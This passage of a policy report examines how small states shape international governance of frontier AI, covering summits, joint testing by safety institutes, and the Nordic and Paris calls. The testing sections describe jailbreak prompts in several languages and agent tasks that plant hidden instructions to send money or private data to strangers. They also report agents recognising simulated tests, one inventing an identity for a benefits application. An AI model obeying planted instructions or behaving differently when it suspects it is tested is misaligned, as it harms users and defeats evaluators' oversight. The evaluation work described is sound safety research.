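The ministers in Seoul came closest to a usable rule. Their statement, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to private groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for these risks with companies and researchers, and to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

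The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. Developers still set their own, a practice the UN's scientific panel criticised in July 2026.

Companies did more than governments to follow up on the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced as the summit opened. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in early February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. These publications are the clearest effect of any summit on developers' conduct,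 but no outside body checks whether companies follow their frameworks, and each company can rewrite its own.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the subject to jobs, energy use and public access to technology. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and warned against a few companies dominating the market. Britain, which had started the series, did not sign. Its government said the text was unclear about global governance in practice and did not deal adequately with national security.

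India's AI Impact Summit attracted the most signatures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations a few days after the meeting and judged that the week had produced few binding commitments. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier", "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation.

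The United States and China have both endorsed two of the declarations, the general one from Bletchley and the one from Delhi that leaves out frontier risk. Only a handful of the countries at Bletchley were small states, among them Ireland and Singapore, but about 40 small states endorsed the Delhi text. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer and want access to AI, which India, as host, made the priority. Access is a legitimate subject for a summit, and may well be more useful to a ministry in Fiji or the Gambia than a risk threshold. But small states joined the summits in greater numbers as the summits stopped working on frontier risk, which the first one had met to discuss.

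### What Switzerland has announced for 2027

Switzerland, with about nine million people, will be the first small state to host a full summit in the series. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are using AI for the prosperity of all and making sure its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed CERN until 2025, is the Swiss delegate for the summit and will recruit senior participants and help shape its results. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in consultations before the summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors may not exert undue influence.

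When President Guy Parmelin announced the plan in Delhi, he said the summit would focus on international law and building commonly accepted rules, and he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not govern AI alone (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). Neither of the priorities published in August mentions international law or frontier models, although the organisers say the framework can accommodate new developments. Albert Rösti, the minister who presented the dates in July, wants Switzerland to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). He also wants developing countries' participation on the agenda, and governance that works in practice (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)).

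The timing is favourable because the summit falls between the second UN Dialogue in New York and the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use Geneva to settle a text they had failed to finish in New York. Switzerland was also one of the 27 countries that promised in Seoul to work on thresholds, so it would be well placed to ask the other 26 what they have done since. As host, it controls the invitations, the agenda and the first draft, but it cannot make the United States or China sign. The United Arab Emirates, a partner for the Geneva meeting, will host the following summit in 2028.

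### A network of testing institutes

Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and Singapore was the only small state among them. The same leaders stated a "shared ambition" to build a network for the science of AI safety, which their institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is again the only small state, and neither China nor India is a member.

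The *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the network's members as "technical organisations". The network can compare methods, run joint tests and publish advice. It cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to run a test or delay a release, and its members do not have to follow its advice. Any power to compel developers belongs to the individual members, above all the EU, whose AI Office enforces the AI Act.

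In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator. The official reason for the new name, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the network's priorities had evolved and that measurement has to keep pace with the technology. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlighted the removal of "safety". Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration, which dislikes both global AI governance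 and talk of safety, to remain in it.

The network has since concentrated on how to run a test properly. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement. For example, the members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is meant to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members could not agree on how much to publish, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to show a dangerous ability also helps people who want to misuse it.

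In July the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which Singapore's institute hosts on its website. It advises outside evaluators on choosing a benchmark, keeping test settings comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

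### Testing two models in ten languages

The network's institutes have tested models together since its launch, when they tried out a joint procedure on Meta's Llama 3.1. Two larger exercises followed. One, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Kiswahili or Korean. This matters for misuse because an attacker can easily switch languages.

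Singapore led the exercise, although the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders too. The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The English test set had 699 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated all or part of the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

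Singapore's team then ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, its free testing software. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm. People at the institutes also judged the answers, and their verdict was used where it differed from the model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly worse than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 points. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The models did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages, which the testers had not expected.

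The automated judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often misjudged answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. This finding is useful to governments that hope to save money by using one model to grade another.

Translation created problems that only people with local knowledge could solve. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's testers pointed out that the copyright had already expired under Canadian law, so a model had no reason to refuse.

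Vij and colleagues treat their figures as only indicative because they tested just two models, ran the test once and had few annotators. They also do not say which model scored 85.1% and which 73.7%, so a ministry in Nairobi choosing between the two cannot learn from the exercise which is safer in Kiswahili, where their scores differed by up to 31 points. Neither model was at the frontier when the report came out, and the prompts on ordinary crime provide little evidence of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

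### Testing agents

In the next exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated so that no agent could do real damage. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a false passport. In others, a harmless job led the agent to a file or website with a hidden instruction to send somebody's money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

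One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the figures for languages. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or could not complete it, so the weaker agent's 77% failure rate is not a rate of harm. In English, roughly 30% of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The two exercises also used different models and tasks. Seah and colleagues reasonably conclude only that keeping agents safe appears to be harder than keeping chatbots safe.

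Automated judges did worse here too. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges treated the request as innocent.

Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. This supports the UN panel's warning that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so building a convincing test environment takes substantial engineering work.

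The results have mainly improved later tests. For the agent exercise, the organisers used two automated judges instead of one, to measure more reliably how well such judges perform. After feedback from the language exercise, they also kept the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheet, so as not to influence them. The network's points of agreement now include the finding that safeguards vary between languages. At Delhi, AI companies voluntarily promised to evaluate their models in several languages, but Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credit the promise to years of work by language researchers and campaigners. There is no public sign that a developer has retrained or held back a model because of the joint tests.

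### How Singapore became a host for AI safety

Singapore set up its safety institute in May 2024 by giving the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had founded two years earlier with 50 million Singapore dollars. Singapore released Moonshot the same month. When the network needed someone to run thousands of prompts in ten languages, Singapore had the software and the staff, and it has four official languages. Panke found that this kind of specialisation works best for small delegations.

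In April 2025, while thousands of AI researchers were in Singapore for a major machine-learning conference, the government invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a meeting on AI safety. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from MIT and from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and members of several safety institutes. The organisers circulated a draft based on existing reviews, including the International AI Safety Report, and revised it in response to participants' comments. They published it in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

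The document divides technical safety research into three areas. Research on assessment would find out how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by measuring dangerous abilities. Research on development would make systems trustworthy from the start by helping engineers specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it works as specified. Research on control would allow people to monitor a system after release and intervene when it misbehaves. Together these are meant to provide several layers of defence, so that a failure in one does not lead directly to disaster.

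The more diplomatic part of the *Consensus* concerns research that rivals can share. Competing aircraft makers share information about accidents because every crash hurts the whole industry. Similarly, an American and a Chinese laboratory could both benefit from sharing better ways to detect a model that is escaping human control, without revealing how to build a more capable one. The participants committed no money and accepted no limits, so the *Consensus* shows which research scientists from both countries consider worthwhile but doesn't indicate what their governments will do. It nevertheless brought Chinese researchers into a discussion that the network of institutes holds without them.

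Singapore has also tried to involve countries with fewer resources. It founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and the forum now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. At the UN in September 2024, Singapore launched an *AI Playbook for Small States*, compiled with Rwanda, which has about 14 million people and is slightly too large to count as a small state in this report. The *Playbook* collects forum members' experience of adopting and governing AI with few specialists and little computing power. It is mostly about using AI well at home and offers ministries little practical guidance on an escaped frontier model.

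In ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, Singapore led the drafting of a guide to AI governance and ethics that ministers endorsed in February 2024. A supplement on generative AI followed a year later. The guide is voluntary for companies. ASEAN takes decisions by consensus and its members are as different as Singapore and Laos, so a stricter text would have been hard to agree on. ASEAN has since decided to create its own AI safety network, as Malaysia proposed.

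### What a poorer country could copy

Singapore's position depends on more than being one of the world's richest countries per person. Norway and Switzerland are rich too, but neither was among the ten countries that signed the Seoul leaders' declaration. Technical skill better explains Singapore's role in the network, since the other members let it run their tests. For the *Consensus*, its good relations with both Washington and Beijing mattered most. Singapore gives the US Navy access to its bases, China is its largest trading partner, and neither government had reason to suspect it of acting for the other. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped organise the meeting, told *Wired* that Singapore knows it will not build the most powerful AI, and so has an interest in getting those who will to talk to each other.

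A poorer small state cannot reproduce these advantages quickly, but basic testing is cheap. Moonshot and the test sets are free, and the computing needed to put 699 prompts to two open models would cost very little. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each of the 1,398 answers, one person could check them all in about 70 hours, or two working weeks. Translation would take longer. A university department in Fiji or Barbados could find out whether a popular model's safeguards hold in a local language, which the developer may not have checked. In a paper for the network on limited resources, France's institute advises evaluators to decide first whose decision the results would change, and to start with light tests.

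Kenya's experience shows the limits of taking part on these terms. Kenya is not a small state, but its institute is among the least well funded in the network. The reports on the two exercises each appear to credit about a dozen people from Singapore and four from Kenya. In the language exercise, the Kenyan team annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while others chose the models and built the tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration" and finds no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the evaluation.

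That criticism is fair for the language exercise but applies less to the agent tests, for which Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools. One of the language exercise's main findings was that literal translation is not good enough, so teams with local knowledge have grounds to ask for a say in the design. A group of small states in the Caribbean or the Pacific could share one team and ask for this before agreeing to annotate anything.

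### Whether a network without authority is worth having

Critics of technical networks object that a test changes nothing if nobody has to act on the result, and that the institutes see only what companies let them see. The joint exercises support this criticism, since the models in the language tests were free to download and required no developer's permission. Access to unreleased frontier models depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies, and Singapore's leading role in the network does not entitle it to the access that Britain or the United States receives. In June 2026 the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for the network's testers.

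Supporters of the network can reply that authority is of little use without a reliable test. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but if its evaluators get a different answer each time they change the settings, the developer can easily challenge their findings. The European Commission belongs to the network and took part in its tests, so it can use methods developed there to enforce a binding law. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 also agreed to build on the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The network's modest aims have also kept the United States involved. Its standards agency, NIST, published the agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* while the administration was rejecting global governance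 of AI.

The reply is convincing about methods but does not solve the problem of access. A network that depends on the cooperation of every member and developer will struggle to publish a bad result with the model's name attached, as the anonymous scores in the language exercise suggest. It has more freedom with open models. The institutes could test each important release, American or Chinese, within days and publish the scores by name. A ministry in a small state could then use those scores to choose which model to buy or install.

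## The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of leaders published declarations on frontier AI. Norway and Finland, small states with about 5.6 million people each, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. France, a middle power and home of the AI developer Mistral, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither declaration is legally binding. The Nordic leaders got more governments to sign, while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also got signatures from some of the AI companies.

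### How Støre and Stubb assembled the call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to warnings from AI companies in early September by telling a news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, reports that he was already in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response and was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week. His partner in the call, Finland's president Alexander Stubb, had said in Ankara in July that a global body for AI should be the next step.

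Five days after Støre's interview appeared, the two men published a joint text signed by 20 other leaders. Leaders on five continents could agree this quickly partly because the text has fewer than 250 words and creates no legal duty, so government lawyers had little to examine. The date was also well chosen, because many of the leaders were travelling to New York for the General Assembly, and Donald Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington three days later.

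### What the leaders ask for

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions the summer's break-ins without naming a company. It makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and evaluations they trust.
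- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model passes a capability threshold.

Together, these demands cover five of the six jobs an international body might do. The UN's scientific panel already does the other, assessing the science, and published its first brief on the same day.

The wording is vaguest on the hardest tasks. The leaders call on companies to accept "mandatory" testing, but only a law can compel an unwilling company to test, and none of the leaders promises to pass one. They ask UN members only to "explore" the idea of the new institution. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a computing centre or publishing a checklist. Some press reports made the proposal sound firmer than it is. For example, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes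 a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is closer to the text, noting that the leaders created no agency, defined no thresholds and set up no compulsory testing.

The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down. Støre said that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and said he preferred cooperation. Both remarks are in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. On this point the governments asked for less than Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had argued for a slower pace nine days earlier. They would probably have gathered fewer signatures if they had asked for a slowdown. The United Arab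 Emirates, for instance, is building some of the world's largest data centres.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer a similar body inside the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN. enikos.gr's *AI*, which relays the interview, takes this as a reference to Trump's scepticism about the organisation. Leaving the question open was sensible at the launch, but it means the signatories have not agreed whether the institution would belong to the UN, which affects who could veto its decisions.

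### Ten small states and ten others

The 22 leaders who signed represented 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Many newspapers wrongly reported that 22 countries had signed. Half of the 20 countries are small states.

| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Small states | Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, Singapore |
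| Middle powers, in a broad sense | Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

The Emirates, with about 11 million people, narrowly miss the first group. Kenya and Kazakhstan count as middle powers only under a definition as loose as that of Schwab and colleagues. The ten small states have about 36 million inhabitants between them, fewer than Canada. Most of the weight behind the call therefore comes from the other ten countries and from the Commission, which is the only signatory that can give orders to a frontier developer.

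The United States, China and Britain did not sign, though Britain has the best-connected testing institute outside the United States. Only eight of the EU's 27 governments were on the first list, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* notes the absence of France, Italy and Poland. No Latin American, Caribbean or Pacific island country was on it. The list does include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the Emirates, all members of the Group of 77, whose governments tend to put capacity before safety at the UN. Under the call, stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI, and every region should have trusted evaluation. Those passages gave developing countries something to support besides restrictions on technology they do not yet have.

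According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call within hours and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word. The text stayed open for further endorsements, and by late November 32 states, a sixth of the UN's members, had joined. The Alliance of Small Island States, which has more members, needed six years and bigger allies to get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement.

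### Paris, 9 November 2026

Macron's declaration grew out of conversations between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. ABC Color, which summarises the French presidency's communiqué, describes a meeting of about fifty people, some in Paris and others by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

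Fewer countries signed than attended the meeting. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the French presidency named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with companies and civil society groups. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Microsoft signed too. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, but the French presidency did not. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would be odd if Japan had signed a common approach that day.

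Of the six states, Bahrain, Finland and Norway are small and the other three are middle powers. All except France, which hosted the Paris meeting, had signed the September call at its launch. The meeting therefore added only one government, and its main gain was the companies.

### What the Paris signatories promised

Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for assessing and managing risks, which would draw on the work of the existing network of testing institutes. They want evaluators to concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. This may be the most useful promise in either declaration for a country without testers. A ministry in Sierra Leone, for example, could look up how two models performed and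 choose between them. The repository's usefulness depends largely on who decides what counts as sensitive. Even in their own language tests, the network's institutes left the models' names off the scores.

Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, which BetaKit describes as permitting "some" independent testing. They also agreed to tell the public what their models can do, where they fail and which risks are known. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already made similar commitments to the European Commission when they signed the EU's Code of Practice, usually in more detail, although the reports they owe under the Code go to regulators. They have now made these commitments to governments outside the EU as well, and partly in public.

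The signatories want better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for this. They set no deadline for reporting, whereas the EU's Code does. A company could take as long to report an incident as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in without breaking any term of the Paris Call that the French presidency has described.

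Developers also promised mechanisms for interrupting a model's operation. These are useful, but OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the June alarm, so a company also needs a rule about when to stop a model. The promise is also weaker for open-weight models, several of which Mistral has released, because a developer cannot switch off downloaded copies.

Governments plan secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisals. Unlike most of what the text proposes, this is something a government can do alone, cheaply and within months, and anyone can later check whether it has. The EU's AI Office already runs such a channel. But most people who work on frontier models live in the United States, so although an official in Oslo or Ottawa could take their reports, their protection against dismissal would depend on American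 law.

Finally, governments pledged to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They hope to both protect victims and give companies legal certainty. These aims may conflict, because a developer gets the most certainty from a rule that limits how much it can owe. The European Commission's experience is discouraging. It proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

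### The two texts side by side

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Initiated by | Norway and Finland | France |
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, ten companies and civil society groups |
| Small states among them | Ten | Three |
| Asked of companies | Mandatory testing before release; access for independent evaluators | Disclosure of known risks; access for independent experts; means of stopping a model |
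| Asked of governments | Common standards; shared incident reports; expertise for all regions | Shared alerts; whistleblower channels; clearer liability |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | None |
| Institution foreseen | UN members to explore a body for standards, verification and convening states | A study of a mechanism for incidents; a public repository of test results |

A promise by OpenAI is in one respect more useful than a demand on OpenAI by Iceland and Latvia, because journalists, customers and staff can hold the company to its own words. But companies sign what they can accept, and including them seems to have meant settling for a more modest institution. As far as the French presidency's account shows, the Paris signatories do not ask for a body that could verify anything.

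More states backed the September call than the Paris Call, but this is weak evidence that governments preferred it. The leaders who signed the September call mostly made demands of companies or of UN members in general, while governments that signed the Paris Call committed to setting up a channel for whistleblowers and settling questions of liability at home.

### Critics, and the replies to them

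Two Norwegian professors dismissed the September call within a week. Morten Goodwin, an AI researcher at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company explores or develops. He does not rule out some value in the long run, but thinks Europe is again regulating when it should be innovating. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, called the text a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanction behind it. Eriksen (2026) also reports in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* that Støre accepts that international control cannot work without the United States and China.

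Langford is clearly right about the law. Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded the point when an interviewer asked him what a call changes. He replied, in effect, that it was a fair question, but that he saw no alternative to using every diplomatic means available when frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. His defence is honest, but it would justify almost any declaration.

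Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, did see an alternative to a global agreement, which he said would take years while the companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He said that governments are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

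Earlier treaties support Spielkamp's point about delay, since even the fastest took more than a year from invitation to signature. But the laws he has in mind are less ready for use than he suggests. Under the AI Act, a model's developer can be fined a billion euros only if its annual sales exceed about 33 billion, and the Act does not provide for prison. Computer-crime laws in the EU and the United States generally punish only intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person at OpenAI meant the models to break into Hugging Face. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers an accident in a test. Still, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions in October, a few weeks after its president had signed the Norwegian-Finnish text, so a government can both support a call and enforce the law. Enforcement in Brussels and Washington would help Kenya or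 Moldova less, because their officials would have no right to see the companies' answers.

Critics of the Paris Call said it had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against its contents, but that voluntary standards had not worked before and would not work now without regulators to follow them up. The Next Web reported a similar complaint from an AI safety group. The Canadian government's interests are also mixed. Shortly before it signed, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a 1.6 billion dollar investment in Cohere, so the state now has money in one of the companies whose conduct it promised to help oversee.

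Macron answered that responsibility has to be shared. The signatories of the Paris Call wrote that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. According to NDTV, Macron also claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone" on independent assessment, incident alerts and accountability. But Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are missing from the French government's list of signatories, although their leaders took part. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign either.

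Neither initiative has a full answer to the absence of the United States and China. Stubb argued that guardrails are in both countries' interest and hoped that a growing list of signatories would draw them in. Macron came closer to involving the United States than the September call did, since Bessent attended his meeting, but the US government did not sign. Press accounts of the participants mention no Chinese official. In practice, the French approach bypasses the US government by collecting promises directly from American companies. That works as long as the companies are willing, but it does not reach Chinese developers unless they choose to join.

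The EU's absence from Paris is stranger, because the AI Office enforces the only binding rules that apply to most of the companies present, and three of the six states that signed are EU members. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list and asked whether Macron was bypassing the Union. If the signatories write their common evaluation framework without the Office, a developer could face one set of tests under the Paris Call and another under EU rules.

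There is no public sign yet that either call has led a developer to run an extra test, report an incident sooner or hold back a release.

### The G20 and the Nordic-Baltic countries

In September Støre said he would be encouraged to see the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 take up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN. The G20 part seems to be happening. On the day of the Paris meeting, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he meant to put AI at the forefront of the G20 in 2027 and offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute.

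The G20 has both the United States and China as members, an advantage neither of the autumn declarations had. But it works by consensus, and none of its member countries is a small state. Norway has attended recent summits only as a guest. If the G20 adopts the idea, the governments that proposed it will have to rely on Britain, Germany or Canada to speak for them.

Norway will have its own forum in 2027, when it chairs the Nordic-Baltic ministers' cooperation on digitalisation. Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen that frontier AI safety would be his main priority as chair, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), published on the same day as the Paris Call. The ministers also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, which addressed their countries' heavy reliance on a few providers of critical infrastructure and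 services. Digital sovereignty and frontier AI safety overlap only partly. For example, moving a Latvian hospital's records to a European cloud provider would reduce its dependence on American companies without making it any safer from an escaped model.

Five Nordic and three Baltic countries take part, and all are small states except Sweden, which has ten and a half million people. Six of the eight were among the first signatories of the September call. Lithuania was not, and neither was Sweden, which had held a general election eight days earlier. The group already agrees on most of the subject and is used to working together, so the chair should not have to spend the year arguing about definitions.

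The eight countries produce a little under 2% of the world's output, so their market is too small for a joint ban to deter a careless developer. More realistically, they could share a small team to test popular models in Norwegian, Finnish, Estonian and the region's other languages, which few outsiders will do for them. They could also agree on a single contact point for developers to alert when an incident occurs. All of them except Norway and Iceland vote on EU legislation, so the meetings give Norway a regular chance to influence governments that help decide the EU's rules. So far Norway has announced a priority, but the ministers have not yet agreed on any such project.

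### What Norway and Finland could do that France could not

Neither Norway nor Finland brought technical authority to the call. They did not sign the Bletchley or Seoul declarations in their own names, and neither has its own place in the network of testing institutes. Singapore had persuaded others to listen to it on frontier AI by providing software and staff. The Nordic leaders relied on acting quickly and on a reputation from other fields, the kind that Christine Ingebritsen described in her work on Scandinavian norm entrepreneurs.

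Norway and Finland's clearest advantage was that they have no frontier developer or national champion to promote. Macron invited the head of Mistral to help make promises about safety, and a sceptic could ask whether France was protecting its own company's place in the market. A sceptic could ask the same about a Canadian, British or American initiative, because a larger country that cares about AI nearly always has a developer to defend or hopes to have one soon. Norway does have some financial interest, since its state oil fund owns shares in most of the world's big listed technology companies. But those shares would lose value if stricter rules hurt the companies, so the government was hardly arguing for its own profit.

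Having small states as sponsors may also have made it easier for others to sign. Kazakhstan, which has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, could endorse a Nordic text without appearing to favour the United States or China. Chancellor Friedrich Merz could support the call without being the European leader who launched it days before Trump met Xi. This is an inference from who signed. None of these governments has explained its choice in these terms, and a larger sponsor did not deter Bahrain, which also signed the French text.

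Stubb gets on unusually well with Trump, who has played golf with him, but their relationship did not produce an American signature. Small states that borrow a great power's influence often begin with such a relationship. Signing, however, would have meant accepting an institution that could check on American companies, and by Tom Long's reasoning, a small partner seldom wins when a great power thinks its basic interests are at stake.

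Norway's oil fund might achieve more than another declaration. It owns, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which finance or own several frontier developers. It could ask these companies to report serious incidents within days and publish the results of outside tests, and it could vote against directors who refuse. It has already sold its shares in makers of cluster munitions on ethical grounds. The fund could not outvote the other owners. Other investors pay attention to its votes because it is independent, and a government that directed those votes for political ends would damage that independence. Very few small states have this option.

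## The Bridgetown summit in Barbados

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, on 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations hosted a one-day AI safety summit on the island. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer, and it is not part of the network of testing institutes. Like most countries, it buys its AI abroad. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, used the summit to say what a small country should be able to demand from its AI suppliers.

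### Why the UN went to Barbados

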